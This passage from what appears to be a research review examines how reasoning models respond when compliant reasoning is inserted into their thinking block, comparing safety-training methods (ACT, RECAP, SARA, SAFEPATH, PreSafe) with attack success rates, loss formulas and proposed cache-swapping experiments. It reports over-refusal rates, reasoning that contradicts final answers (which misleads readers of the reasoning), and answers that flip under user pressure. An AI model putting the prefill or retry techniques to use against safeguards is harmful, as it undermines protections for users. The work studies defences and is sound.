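The second term is probably small in many cases. Ri and colleagues cut models' reasoning off at several points and sampled eight responses from each. They scored disagreement among the responses from 0, when all had the same outcome, to a maximum of 1. The average was below 0.2 when the models had only the first fifth of their reasoning, and it fell as they got more. One dissenting response in twenty would give a score of about 0.2. But those models had written the reasoning themselves. A defended model that reads a compliant trace may be less consistent,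 because its training favors refusing and the trace favors complying. Sampling eight responses to each of a few requests would test this.

Any additional samples may be better used on more traces per request than on more responses per trace. Yamaguchi and colleagues sampled 15 responses after each of several opening sentences of reasoning and found that sentences with almost the same meaning could lead to consistently different refusal rates. A result from one trace per request may therefore depend on how that trace happens to be worded, and sampling more responses from the same trace would not reveal this.

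The test needs several responses per request if an attacker could also retry. X's 96% refusal rate could mean that it always complies with 4 of the 100 requests and always refuses the rest, or that it complies with every request 4% of the time. One response per request isn't enough to distinguish these cases. In the second case, an attacker who tried each request 20 times would get a compliant response to $1 - 0.96^{20}$, or about 56%, of the requests.

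## How models trained in other ways respond to compliant reasoning

Shah and colleagues tested only ACT and BCT. Other researchers have inserted harmful reasoning into models with ordinary safety training, and into models they had trained to recover from it. Most of these experiments were easier to pass than the original test, because the inserted text was usually just the beginning of a chain of thought, so the model could go on reasoning, and most of the requests were openly harmful.

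### Models with ordinary safety training

Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, tested 32 open-weight models with 3 to 235 billion parameters. They had another model rewrite each harmful request as the opening of a willing chain of thought. They placed this text either at the end of the user's message or at the start of the tested model's output, so only its position relative to the assistant-turn boundary differed.

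The text raised the average attack success rate much more at the start of the output (by 34.6 percentage points with reasoning on and 41.4 with reasoning off) than at the end of the user's message (by 2.8 and 5.0 points). The 41.4-point increase was 3.4-fold, which implies a rise from about 17% to 59%. For ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct, the rate rose from 0.6% to 96.5%.

The 3.4-fold figure doesn't strictly measure the effect of inserted reasoning, because with reasoning off, the thinking block is empty and the inserted text is part of the response. Li and colleagues also counted an attack as successful if either the thoughts or the answer were harmful. On SorryBench, a collection of harmful requests, inserting text with reasoning on raised the average share of harmful thoughts across four models from 10.9% to 30.6%, but raised the share of harmful answers only from 10.8% to 17.0%. Some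 of the harmful thoughts may also be false alarms, because the guard model occasionally flagged reasoning that only discussed harm.

Further reasoning often helped a model recover from the inserted text. On one set of plainly harmful instructions, GPT-OSS-120B produced no harmful output after the strongest inserted text when it could reason, but did so 35.2% of the time with reasoning off.

Commercial models from late 2025 responded very differently to the same instructions. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 75.8% for Gemini 3 Pro, but only from 1.9% to 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it stayed at 0.2% for GPT-5.2. Some of these differences may arise because some services start a new message instead of continuing the inserted one.

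The source of the inserted reasoning matters too. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Smith and colleagues (2026) had models continue from the first 200 words of another model's reasoning. They mainly used DeepSeek's distilled models, which are Qwen and Llama models trained on reasoning from the much larger DeepSeek-R1. GPT-4o judged whether the responses to 313 harmful requests were safe.

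Openings from the least safe model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, lowered the safety scores of four larger models by 36.4%. Openings from the safest model, which has 32 billion, raised the scores of four smaller models by 91.7%. Both figures are averages of relative changes, and the second is large mainly because the smallest model's score rose from 14.0 to 51.1. In percentage points, the two effects are about equal, with a drop of 21 and a rise of 20.

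When Peng and colleagues gave the 32-billion-parameter model its own opening, its score only rose from 72.2 to 74.4, so inserting text had little effect in itself. They also tested Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which scored 95.2 without an insertion, 76.7 with the weak model's openings and 84.4 with the safer model's. Its score presumably fell because its own reasoning was safer than either model's.

Models follow inserted reasoning on other subjects too. On a set of mathematics problems, the largest distilled model's accuracy fell from 89.8% to 82.8% when it had to continue the smallest model's reasoning. The smallest model's accuracy rose from 77.8% to 91.2% when it continued the largest model's reasoning. Complying after a compliant trace may therefore have little to do with safety training and could just be how reasoning models usually use the text in their thinking block.

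### RECAP: training on bad reasoning

Peng and colleagues then used bad reasoning to train models. Their method, RECAP (robust safety alignment via counter-aligned prefilling), is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model makes several attempts at each prompt and training makes the better attempts more probable. In RECAP, some of the attempts begin partway through a bad chain of thought:

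1. For a harmful prompt, a model with weak safety training supplies up to 500 words of reasoning that leans towards helping. For a harmless prompt, an overcautious model supplies reasoning that leans towards refusing.
2. The model in training continues the reasoning and writes a response. It does this 16 times for each prompt.
3. A reward model scores only the response. It favours safe responses to harmful prompts and helpful responses to harmless ones.
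4. Training makes the tokens of above-average attempts more probable and those of below-average attempts less probable.

If attempt $i$ out of $G$ earns reward $R_i$, its advantage over the others is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

Apart from limits on the size of each step and an adjustment for length, training increases the sum

$$\sum_{i=1}^{G} \sum_{t=t_0}^{n_i} \hat{A}_i \, \frac{q_{i,t}}{q^{\text{old}}_{i,t}},$$

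where $n_i$ is the number of tokens in attempt $i$, $q_{i,t}$ is the probability that the updated model gives to token $t$ of that attempt, and $q^{\text{old}}_{i,t}$ is the token's probability under the model that made the attempt.

The loss starts at token $t_0$, which is 1 for an ordinary prompt. If the first $\ell$ tokens are inserted, $t_0$ is $\ell + 1$, which masks the inserted tokens from training. Without this mask, every successful recovery would also reinforce the bad reasoning before it, and the model would learn to write such reasoning itself.

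The algorithm discards prompts on which all 16 attempts fail or all succeed, since there is nothing to compare. This may partly explain why bad openings help. A model that already refuses a plain request every time learns nothing more from it, but after a bad opening it may fail on some attempts and succeed on others.

The training set contained 1,000 harmful prompts, 1,000 harmless prompts that tend to cause over-refusal, and 3,000 mathematics problems. Half of the safety prompts began with inserted reasoning, and none of the mathematics problems did. For comparison, Peng and colleagues trained the same models on the same prompts with standard reinforcement learning and no insertions. The table shows results for distilled models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The first four rows give the percentage of safe responses, and the last two give the percentage of helpful responses.

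| Test | 8B, undefended | 8B, standard | 8B, RECAP | 14B, undefended | 14B, standard | 14B, RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 57.8 | 96.8 | 99.7 | 68.7 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Same requests, bad opening inserted | 45.1 | 79.2 | 98.7 | 49.2 | 80.5 | 98.1 |
| WildJailbreak jailbreaks | 24.4 | 72.9 | 88.8 | 34.4 | 77.6 | 91.7 |
| Fortress jailbreaks | 60.8 | 68.9 | 86.8 | 57.9 | 67.9 | 80.2 |
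| XSTest harmless requests | 90.4 | 78.0 | 91.9 | 96.0 | 96.8 | 96.8 |
| Fortress harmless requests | 90.0 | 82.8 | 91.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 | 97.6 |

After standard training, both models looked almost perfectly safe on plain requests, but their safety scores fell by about 18 points when their reasoning started with a prefilled compliant opening. The RECAP models' scores fell by 1 point. The RECAP models had trained on openings from a different model than the one used in the test, so they didn't simply learn to recognize one model's writing, although both sources were distilled Qwen models and may write alike.

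RECAP did not increase over-refusal on either model. Standard training increased it on the smaller model, where the share of helpful responses on XSTest fell from 90.4% to 78.0%. RECAP probably did better because its training included harmless prompts with refusing reasoning, on which a model that always refused would have received no reward.

### RECAP with all of its reasoning replaced

In a RECAP experiment close to the test that Shah and colleagues ran, Peng and colleagues replaced the whole chain of thought, so the model had to go straight to its response. The 8B model responded safely to 98.08% of the 313 requests after RECAP training and 70.29% after standard training. The 14B model responded safely to 96.49% and 73.48%, respectively.

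This result is stronger than the one with partial openings. During training, the RECAP models could always correct the reasoning by continuing it. A closed prefill removed that option, but they still gave safe responses almost every time.

The result isn't directly comparable with the 98% for ACT. These were plain requests, which are easier to refuse than jailbreaks that the undefended model has already answered. A "safe" response can also be a harmless answer rather than a refusal. If the inserted traces came from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model as the other test openings, some may not have been compliant, because that model gave safe responses to 14% of these requests.

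The RECAP models also withstood repeated attempts. After the model recovered and answered, the experimenters added a sentence telling it to start over and inserted the bad opening again. After three rounds, 97.4% of the RECAP model's responses were safe, compared with 69.7% after standard training.

RECAP made the models correct their reasoning more often than standard training did when they could continue it. GPT-4o checked the 14-billion-parameter model's chains of thought for places where the model revised an earlier claim or recognised something as unsafe. When a bad opening was inserted, it found such places in 83.4% of chains of thought from the RECAP version and 59.7% from the version with standard training. On WildJailbreak, with nothing inserted, the figures were 74.2% and 43.9%.

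### Which features of the training matter

Peng and colleagues varied the share, length and source of the inserted reasoning on the 8-billion-parameter model. In these runs they inserted reasoning only into harmful prompts.

Raising the share of harmful prompts with a bad opening from zero to 100% increased safety after a bad opening from 87.5% to 97.4%, with most of the gain achieved by 25%. On WildJailbreak, safety peaked at 85.8% when the share was 75% and fell to 80.4% at 100%. The paper's suggested explanation is that a model which never starts its own reasoning on harmful prompts doesn't learn to start it safely. A high share also made the model refuse slightly more harmless requests, so the final choice was 50%.

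Longer openings improved safety up to 500 words. Safety after a bad opening was 93.0% with 100 words, 96.8% with 300 and 98.4% with 500. With 700 words it fell to 97.1%, and helpfulness on XSTest fell to 86.8%, from about 92% with the shorter openings.

The source of the openings made the largest difference. After a bad opening, 96.8% of responses were safe when the model had trained with unsafe openings, 82.4% when it had trained without openings, and 57.8% when it had trained with safe openings. A model that always starts from good reasoning can get its reward by following it, so it gets no practice in recovering from bad reasoning. The model trained with safe openings also did worse on plain requests, with 71.9% safe responses, because the mask kept it from learning to write the good openings itself.

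The safe openings produced much the same weakness that Shah and colleagues suspected in BCT, which also trains only on refusals that follow sound reasoning.

RECAP's training does not target the assistant-turn boundary. The reward depends only on the response, and the training objective sums only over tokens that the model writes. Yet RECAP models pass a test much like the one that ACT models passed. RECAP could have changed the boundary states as a side effect, since training changes parameters that the model uses at every token, and Peng and colleagues studied only behaviour. But a model can evidently learn to refuse after compliant reasoning through practice alone, so passing the test does not distinguish models trained at the boundary from those trained in other ways.

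### When the reasoning and the answer disagree

After an open prefill, a model can recover in its reasoning or only in its answer. Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, scored the two separately. They counted a chain of thought as safe if at least one sentence recognised the harm and turned away from helping, or if a guard model judged the whole chain safe. If $r_i$ is 1 for safe reasoning and 0 otherwise, and $s_i$ does the same for the answer, the mismatch rate over $n$ outputs is

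$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[r_i \neq s_i].$$

Three human readers checked 100 outputs without insertions, and the automatic labels agreed with their majority on 92.

Zhou and colleagues inserted an opening of a little over 100 tokens, most of it written by the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model. In an 8-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model, the mismatch rate rose from 5.8% to 37.4%, while the share of safe answers fell only from 99.4% to 97.4%. Only 2.6% of the answers were unsafe, so at least 34.8% of the outputs must have combined unsafe reasoning with a safe answer.

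GPT-OSS-20B gave nearly as many safe answers after the insertion (98.7%) as before it, but its mismatch rate was only 1.6%. In 97.8% of cases, its reasoning included a sentence that recognised the harm and turned away from it. Both models therefore passed, but GPT-OSS-20B usually corrected its reasoning, while Gemma 4 often did not. Neither had any training beyond its developer's. A refusal rate near 98% on plain requests with short insertions would therefore not distinguish an ACT model from some ordinary ones.

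The paper calls these mismatches "deceptive safety alignment". That name seems wrong for a safe answer that follows inserted reasoning, because the experimenter wrote the unsafe reasoning and the model hasn't hidden anything. In a refusal test, this mismatch is the desired result. A low mismatch rate isn't necessarily good, since a model whose reasoning and answer both comply has no mismatch. This may be why the 14-billion-parameter distilled model's rate fell slightly after the insertion, from 26.2% to 25.6%, even though both its reasoning and its answers became less safe.

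A mismatch between a model's reasoning and its final response matters for oversight, because someone who reads the reasoning will get a false impression of what the model is about to do.

Zhou and colleagues also compared several safety training methods, including their own, SARA, on two distilled models after the same kind of insertion. STAR-1 and SafeChain train a model to imitate examples of safe reasoning followed by safe answers. SAFEPATH trains only the first few tokens of the reasoning. The figures are percentages.

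| Training | 8B, safe answer | 8B, harm recognised in reasoning | 8B, mismatch | 14B, safe answer | 14B, harm recognised in reasoning | 14B, mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 87.9 | 53.4 | 33.2 | 53.7 | 32.9 | 25.6 |
| STAR-1 | 88.2 | 35.5 | 45.3 | 47.3 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| SafeChain | 80.8 | 23.6 | 53.4 | 63.6 | 37.7 | 32.9 |
| SAFEPATH | 81.5 | 27.2 | 52.1 | 61.7 | 34.5 | 38.0 |
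| RECAP | 99.4 | 57.8 | 29.1 | 99.0 | 70.9 | 19.5 |
| SARA | 97.4 | 75.1 | 14.7 | 95.9 | 77.0 | 15.3 |

Training models to imitate safe reasoning gave them little protection against prefilled unsafe reasoning. STAR-1, one such method, made no real difference to the smaller model's safety and left the larger model somewhat less safe. This fits the results for BCT, another method of this kind.

RECAP training produced the safest answers in both models, but the smaller model's reasoning identified the harm only 57.8% of the time. At least 28% of that model's outputs combined unsafe reasoning with a safe answer. RECAP models therefore sometimes recover by correcting their reasoning, but they often recover without correcting it.

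Models may not need to see inserted reasoning during training to resist it later. When Zhou and colleagues retrained RECAP without the insertions, using only reinforcement learning on final answers, the smaller model still gave safe answers 99.8% of the time after a bad opening. The larger model did so 92.7% of the time, compared with 99.0% for full RECAP. Peng and colleagues found a bigger gap on the larger model, with 80.5% safe answers after standard training, but they used different training prompts, insertions and judges. On at least one model, rewarding safe answers was enough to pass this version of the test, without any training on bad openings or aimed at the boundary.

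SARA rewards the reasoning as well as the answer. For a harmful prompt, the reward is

$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\, R^{\text{cot}} \left(1 - \frac{k}{N}\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, R^{\text{ans}},$$

where $R^{\text{cot}}$ and $R^{\text{ans}}$ are safety scores for the reasoning and the answer, $N$ is the number of sentences in the reasoning, and $k$ is the number of sentences before the first one that recognises the harm and turns away. If no sentence does, $k = N$ and the reasoning earns nothing. The reward halved RECAP's mismatch rate on the smaller model, at the cost of slightly fewer safe answers on both.

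The authors say the mismatches occur because models distinguish harmful from harmless requests more clearly when they begin to answer than when they begin to reason. They compared internal states for the two kinds of request just before the reasoning and just before the answer. In GPT-OSS-20B and two distilled models, the states were much further apart before the answer. But they skipped the reasoning for the second measurement, so it doesn't show what the states look like after a compliant trace.

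### SAFEPATH: a safe opening

Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *SAFEPATH*, trained models to begin their reasoning about harmful prompts with eight fixed tokens, "Let's think about safety first". The training covers only these tokens and does not constrain the reasoning that follows. Training an 8-billion-parameter distilled model took 20 steps and a minute and a half.

Training on the short opening cut that model's rate of harmful responses to plain requests from the StrongREJECT set from 37.3% to zero, and the success rate of PAIR jailbreaks from 95.0% to 26.3%. Jeung and colleagues also found that the model sometimes repeated the phrase later in its reasoning, although they had trained it to use the phrase only at the start. The phrase appeared an average of 0.2 times per math problem, 1.7 times on plain harmful requests and more than 8 times under PAIR.

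The improvement was smaller when the researchers put a compliant sentence at the start of the thinking block. The attack success rate fell from 18.1% to 8.6% on the 8-billion-parameter model and from 26.2% to 18.6% on a 7-billion-parameter model. The inserted sentence sits where the model has learned to write its safety phrase, so the defence works only if the model produces the phrase later or has become more cautious in general. This was a mild form of the attack because it inserted only one sentence.

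SAFEPATH did worse with the longer insertions that Zhou and colleagues used. On the smaller of their two models, it reduced safe answers from 87.9% to 81.5% and halved the share of chains that recognised the harm. On the larger model, it raised safe answers, but only from 53.7% to 61.7%. An attacker can therefore easily replace an early decision that the model writes in its thinking block.

SAFEPATH can also cause a lot of over-refusal. In the comparison by Zhou and colleagues, the larger model gave helpful responses to 97.8% of the harmless requests in OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal, before any added training. This fell to 66.1% after SAFEPATH, compared with 90.2% after STAR-1. The effect seems to depend on the model, since SAFEPATH lowered the share of helpful responses on XSTest from 92.7% to 61.6% for the larger model but raised it from 66.5% to 70.9% for the smaller one.

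A phrase can have some effect even without training. Jeung and colleagues inserted a safety reminder at the beginning or end of untrained models' reasoning. The rate of harmful responses was 30.4 points lower on one model and 18.1 points lower on another when the reminder came at the beginning than when a similar one came at the end. A late reminder has to counteract everything the model has already written, much as a model has to overcome a full compliant trace to refuse in its response.

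### PreSafe: a decision before the reasoning

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models ...*, noticed that distilled models were much safer with reasoning turned off. Their method, PreSafe, trains a reasoning model's internal states to match the decisions of a safe model, such as one without reasoning.

They first trained a small classifier to predict whether the safe model would refuse a prompt. They then added a temporary output to the reasoning model, which computes its own refusal probability $p_j$ from the average of the last-layer states over prompt $j$, before any reasoning. Training pushes this towards the classifier's probability $p'_j$ by minimising

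$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\left[p'_j \log p_j + (1-p'_j)\log(1-p_j)\right],$$

where $M$ is the number of prompts. A second loss trains the model to refuse harmful prompts immediately, without reasoning, and to reason as usual about harmless ones. The temporary output is removed after training.

PreSafe reduced the attack success rate on six models to between zero and 3.7% for PAIR jailbreaks, and to between 2.9% and 7.1% for StrongREJECT requests. WildJailbreak attacks still succeeded 14.0% to 24.8% of the time. Much of the gain came from the loss term on the internal states. On a 7-billion-parameter distilled model, adding this term reduced the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks from 53.6% to 18.8%.

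The trained models refused between 7.0% and 13.8% of 500 harmless instructions, and four of the six refused more than they had before training. These rates are high for everyday instructions that weren't chosen to look harmful.

Chen and colleagues tested PreSafe with jailbreaks and not with inserted reasoning, so its main experiments don't show whether the early decision survives a compliant trace. It might survive because PreSafe, like ACT, trains states that come before the thinking block, where an inserted trace can't change them. But it might not, because the loss requires only that a decision to refuse be readable from those states, and the model may not use that information when it begins a response. The model has also learned to refuse without writing any reasoning, so a closed prefill would put it in a position it never reached on harmful prompts during training.

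The version trained without the loss on internal states would make a good control because it learned the same immediate refusals from the same prompts. An experimenter could prefill both versions with the same compliant traces. If only the full version kept refusing, the likely cause would be the training of the early states.

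## What a refusal after compliant reasoning shows, and what it does not

Shah and colleagues infer from the ACT models' refusals after compliant traces that these models had encoded refusal before the reasoning began. A good argument supports this inference, but several other explanations predict the same refusals.

### The case for an early decision

ACT never rewards a refusal and, unlike RECAP, gives the model no practice in refusing after compliant reasoning. If the model still refuses, the refusal must come from the changes that training made to bring the boundary states closer to their targets.

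An inserted trace can't undo that change because it comes after the boundary, and the model can still attend to the boundary states when it begins its response. A closed prefill also removes safe reasoning, the other obvious source of a refusal, because the thinking block contains none and the model can't add any.

Research on models that don't reason makes it plausible that a decision could be made at the boundary. Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* that models' safety decisions rely heavily on information gathered at the template tokens between the request and the answer. In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) trained small chat models in narrow habits, such as answering in German or refusing everything. In one model, nearly all of the effect appeared at the nine template tokens just before the answer. Their explanation is that training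 tends to write a behaviour into tokens that are the same in every training example. ACT's boundary tokens are the same in every example by design.

### A second look at the request

The loss covers six tokens, but the parameters it changes operate on every token. In four of the five models, Shah and colleagues added trainable parameters only to the parts of attention that help determine which earlier tokens each token draws information from and what information it passes to later tokens. In Phi-4-reasoning, they also covered a third part, which helps determine which later tokens draw on a given token. The model uses these altered parts when it reads the request and the inserted trace, and when it writes the response. The request stays in the context throughout, so the model has everything it needs to assess it again at the end of the thinking block.

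A model trained with ACT may well detect the harm again after its reasoning ends. To make the boundary states for a disguised request match those for the plain one, the model has to learn to recognize the harm behind the disguise. Having learned to do this at the run of template tokens before the reasoning, it could do the same at the run after it. In GPT-OSS-20B the two runs are almost identical, since a closed prefill ends with the six tokens that ACT trains on, except that "final" replaces "analysis". Just before the response, the model probably recomputes much of what ACT taught it to compute before the reasoning. *Any-Depth Alignment* found something similar in ordinary models, where a safety signal reappeared at assistant headers inserted partway through the output.

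A stored decision and a recomputed one therefore predict the same result. Bayes' rule shows how little a refusal does to separate them:

$$\frac{P(\text{stored} \mid \text{refusals})}{P(\text{recomputed} \mid \text{refusals})} = \frac{P(\text{refusals} \mid \text{stored})}{P(\text{refusals} \mid \text{recomputed})} \times \frac{P(\text{stored})}{P(\text{recomputed})}.$$

If nearly every response would be a refusal under both explanations, the first fraction on the right is close to 1, and even 82 refusals out of 82 barely change the odds. The same result is overwhelming evidence against the idea that the ACT model can refuse only after safe reasoning. Assuming independent requests, a model that refused half the time without such reasoning would refuse all 82 with a probability of only $0.5^{82} \approx 2 \times 10^{-25}$.

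The ACT models might also refuse any elaborate role-play, harmful or not. They do not refuse everything, since they still answered most MMLU questions correctly. A model might also refuse because it detects that the inserted text is not its own, but ACT would have to have taught it to do this when BCT did not.

### What each explanation predicts

The table lists the results each explanation predicts for harmful requests with each of the three kinds of prefill, and for similarly disguised harmless requests with a compliant trace inserted. It separates stored decisions that affect everything the model writes afterwards from those that affect only the response.

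| Explanation | Closed prefill | Open prefill | Response prefill | Harmless request, compliant trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored decision, affects everything after it | Refuses | Reasoning turns against helping almost at once | Refuses | Complies |
| Stored decision, affects only the response | Refuses | Reasoning goes on planning to help, then the response refuses | Refuses | Complies |
| Recomputed decision | Refuses | Reasoning may turn at any point, or only the response refuses | Refuses | Complies |
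| Blanket refusal | Refuses | Refuses, early or late | Refuses | Refuses |
| Suspicion of foreign text | Refuses | Reasoning questions or drops the trace | Refuses | Refuses or starts afresh, but complies after its own trace |

The closed prefill, which is the main experiment, gives the same result under every explanation.

Even with a response prefill, the model could recompute at the closing tag whether to refuse, although the inserted sentence occupies the place where a refusal would normally start. The model computes internal states for the closing tag regardless of who supplied the words that follow. If it reassesses the request there, it can still use the result after the inserted sentence.

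Testing harmless requests with inserted reasoning would separate the last two explanations from the rest, but Shah and colleagues didn't do this. That leaves the open prefill, which they ran on one model.

### The 342 tokens

With the thinking block left open, the ACT version of Qwen3-8B continued the compliant reasoning for an average of 342 tokens, perhaps fifteen sentences, before shifting toward refusal. The boundary states were available to it at every one of those tokens. If they had contained a decision that governed everything written afterwards, the model should have shifted within a sentence or two.

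The model refused sooner with the other two prefills. With the same boundary states and a closed thinking block, it refused in the first sentence of the published example. After a response prefill, it refused straight after the inserted sentence. Shah and colleagues' claim that ACT's "representational pressure overrides the trajectory within one sentence" is true of the response, but in the thinking block the override took hundreds of tokens. So the model seems to refuse only once it has begun to address the user. Either a stored decision that affects only the response or a reassessment at the closing tag would explain this.

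Neither explains why the model switched to refusing while it was still thinking. If the decision to refuse affected only the response, the model would plan to help until the end of the reasoning block and then refuse. Perhaps the model had started drafting an answer in its reasoning, and the draft triggered the same reaction as a real response. Or the boundary states may have favoured refusal all along, but the compliant text outweighed them at first.

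The model could also have reassessed the request from time to time as it reasoned. If it is equally likely to turn to refusal at every token, an average wait of 342 tokens means a chance of about 0.3% per token, or 6% per twenty-token sentence. About 37% of runs would then take longer than average to turn, and 5% would take more than 1,000 tokens.

Shah and colleagues report only the average turning point, but the individual ones would help to choose between these accounts. If drafting triggers the turn, the turning points should cluster where the model begins to draft, however many tokens into the reasoning that is. If the inserted text outweighs the boundary states for a while, a shorter inserted trace should lead to an earlier turn.

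### What compliance shows

Compliance after an inserted trace shows that the trace can override whatever refusal the model would otherwise have given. Li, Zhen and colleagues found that this is common in models with ordinary safety training. Compliance doesn't show that the model normally decides while it reasons, because an early decision may normally determine the content of the reasoning.

Suppose a manager decides to reject an application and then writes a memo giving the reasons. A clerk acts on the memo. If someone replaces it with a memo recommending approval, the clerk approves the application. The clerk evidently follows the memo, but the manager had still decided before writing the original.

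The test also replaces the model's own reasoning with a compliant trace. It therefore bypasses $p(r \mid x)$, the process that determines what reasoning the model writes, and measures only how the model responds to that one trace. A model that settles on refusal before it starts reasoning, and then always writes refusing reasoning, can fail the test, as can a model that weighs each request as it reasons.

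Some reasoning models may decide before they reason, and others while they reason. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, could usually predict whether a model would call a software tool before it began reasoning. When they steered the model towards the opposite choice, it often made up a justification in its reasoning. One model, asked to play a song when it had only a volume control, concluded that it should set the volume to 100. But they steered the model both before and during its reasoning, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of an early decision. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) found that steering hardly changed the answers of GPT-OSS-20B, and *Why2Speak* (2026) describes a reasoning model whose decision became readable only towards the end of its reasoning.

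A model that refuses after prefilled compliant reasoning has some route from the request to a refusal that doesn't depend on its written reasoning. If a model complies instead, any such route is too weak to produce a refusal after that particular trace, though it might produce one after a shorter or less explicit trace. Neither result shows when a model decides whether to refuse in ordinary use.

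### Answers that depart from their reasoning

A refusal after a plan to help is one case of an answer that contradicts the reasoning before it. Such contradictions also occur without inserted text or safety training. In *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (May 2026) asked reasoning models factual questions and then challenged each answer eight times, for example by asking "Are you sure?" or suggesting a wrong answer. At every round, a judge model read the reasoning and identified the answer it reached. The researchers then looked at the first round in which a correct answer became wrong.

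In about half of these cases, the reasoning still reached the correct answer. For example, when asked where tonsillar tissue is found, Qwen3-32B correctly chose option C. After one "Are you sure?", its reasoning reached C again, but it answered D. A second judge, GPT-4o, agreed with the reading of the reasoning in 86 of 100 such cases, disagreed in one, and judged the reasoning inconclusive in the rest. GPT-OSS-20B, one of the models in the refusal experiment, showed the same pattern, but it changed a correct answer only 31 times.

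The paper attributes the mismatch to reasoning because it was much rarer with reasoning turned off. The effect looks weaker in the counts. On one set of general-knowledge questions, Qwen3-32B changed 67 correct answers to wrong ones with reasoning on, and its reasoning was still correct in 34 of those cases. With reasoning off, it changed 179, and what it wrote still supported the correct answer in 23. Reasoning therefore added 11 mismatches, while the other changes fell from 156 to 33. That fall accounts for most of the difference in the share of changes that were mismatches.

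These wrong answers apparently did not come from a decision made before the reasoning. Li, Krishnan and Padman checked the probabilities of the answer letters immediately after the reasoning ended. The correct letter was still the most probable in 84% of the mismatches, and its probability averaged 0.82 across all mismatches. Some of the wrong answers may have been due to chance in sampling. The researchers suspect that the model picked up the user's suggestion while writing its response, since the problem was worst in rounds where the user had named a wrong letter.

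This resembles a recomputed decision, because the response draws on the conversation again and reaches a different conclusion from the reasoning. Giving in to a user differs from refusing, and the mechanism may differ too. But the study shows that a response can contradict its reasoning without an earlier decision to do so, and an ACT model's refusal could arise in the same way.

### Proposed control: the plain request with compliant reasoning

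The experiments from here on are proposals that Shah and colleagues did not run. The easiest needs no access to the model's internal states. If ACT achieved its training target exactly and changed nothing else, any decision stored in an ACT model's boundary states would be one that the undefended model already stores when it reads the plain request. The experimenter can test how robust that decision is by giving the undefended model the plain request and inserting the compliant trace.

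If the undefended model refuses as often as the ACT model does, boundary states of this kind may be enough to explain ACT's result. If it often complies, ACT must be doing more than copying states, and a reassessment at the end of the thinking block becomes more likely. The comparison favours the stored explanation, because a model can recognise a plain request more easily than a disguised one, at whatever point it assesses the request.

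The outcome will probably vary between models. Experiments by Li, Zhen and colleagues suggest that the boundary states of ordinary models often fail to prevent compliance, but GPT-OSS-20B answered safely almost every time after the short insertions that Zhou and colleagues used.

### Proposed exchange of weights

A more direct experiment uses one model to process the request and the other to write the response. As a transformer processes text, it saves two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every token at every layer, and attention uses them when the model processes later tokens. In a standard transformer, these saved numbers, called the KV cache, are the only route by which earlier text influences later text. The ACT model and the undefended model have the same structure, so either can continue from a cache that the other has filled.

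The experimenter would fill the cache with one model up to the last boundary token, then switch to the other model for the compliant trace, the end of the thinking block and the response. There are two ways to do this, with four possible results.

| ACT model reads the request, undefended model does the rest | Undefended model reads the request, ACT model does the rest | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
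| Refuses | Complies | Stored decision: the refusal depends on states formed before the reasoning |
| Complies | Refuses | Recomputed decision: the trained weights produce the refusal after the boundary |
| Refuses | Refuses | Either route is enough alone |
| Complies | Complies | The refusal needs both, for example a stored decision that only the trained weights can read |

Loos and Eberle ran this kind of exchange on three chat models with up to 8 billion parameters and reasoning turned off. They trained each model on 12 tasks and swapped caches with the untrained version in both directions. One task was to refuse harmless requests. At their standard learning rate, the untrained model refused when it continued from the trained model's cache, and the trained model mostly stopped refusing when it continued from the untrained model's cache.

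At a learning rate ten times higher, $10^{-4}$, however, one of the trained models refused in 100% of its responses even when the untrained model had processed the prompt up to its last token. Shah and colleagues used this higher rate to train ACT against jailbreaks. The two methods differ in other ways, most importantly because Loos and Eberle trained on responses and ACT trains on boundary states. Still, their result makes it quite possible that an ACT model's refusal would be in place before the reasoning and that the model could also produce it again afterwards, in which case the question of when it decides would have no single answer.

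Mixing two models can also degrade the text. Loos and Eberle found that responses generally stayed coherent, but in one task 17% to 41% of them got stuck in repetitive loops. An experimenter should count such responses separately and run the same exchange on harmless requests, to check that a refusal isn't just a reaction to a mismatched cache.

### Proposed exchange of boundary states

Exchanging the weights replaces everything the model computed from the request. To test whether the decision is stored at the boundary in particular, the experimenter would keep the ACT model throughout and replace only its cached keys and values for the six boundary tokens with those the undefended model computes from the same disguised request. If the ACT model then complies after the compliant trace, its refusal depended on the boundary states. If the undefended model refuses when given the ACT model's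 boundary states, those states are sufficient to cause refusal. Together, the two results would strongly support Shah and colleagues' reading.

All six tokens should be changed together. In *Question, Then Affirm* (2026), replacing the state of a single token never removed a refusal, but replacing the states of all 22 tokens from the final punctuation mark to the end of the prompt removed it in all seven cases tested.

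If the ACT model still refuses after the exchange, it may still have decided early. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) found that the states with the strongest effect on refusal can lie in the middle of the prompt instead of at its end. A decision stored at the request's tokens would survive an exchange at the boundary, and the model would use it when it began its response. Repeating the exchange with the request's tokens included would test for this. If the refusal disappears only then, the model was relying on something it computed while reading the request, which could be a finished decision or just the information it needs to make a new one.

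The reverse exchange also needs a harmless control, because Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, found that inserting an internal state from a harmless request restored refusals just as well as inserting one from a harmful request. For this control, the undefended model would receive the ACT model's boundary states from a harmless request of the same length. If it also refuses then, the exchange has disrupted the model, and the refusals are not evidence of a stored decision.

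### Proposed switch at the closing tag

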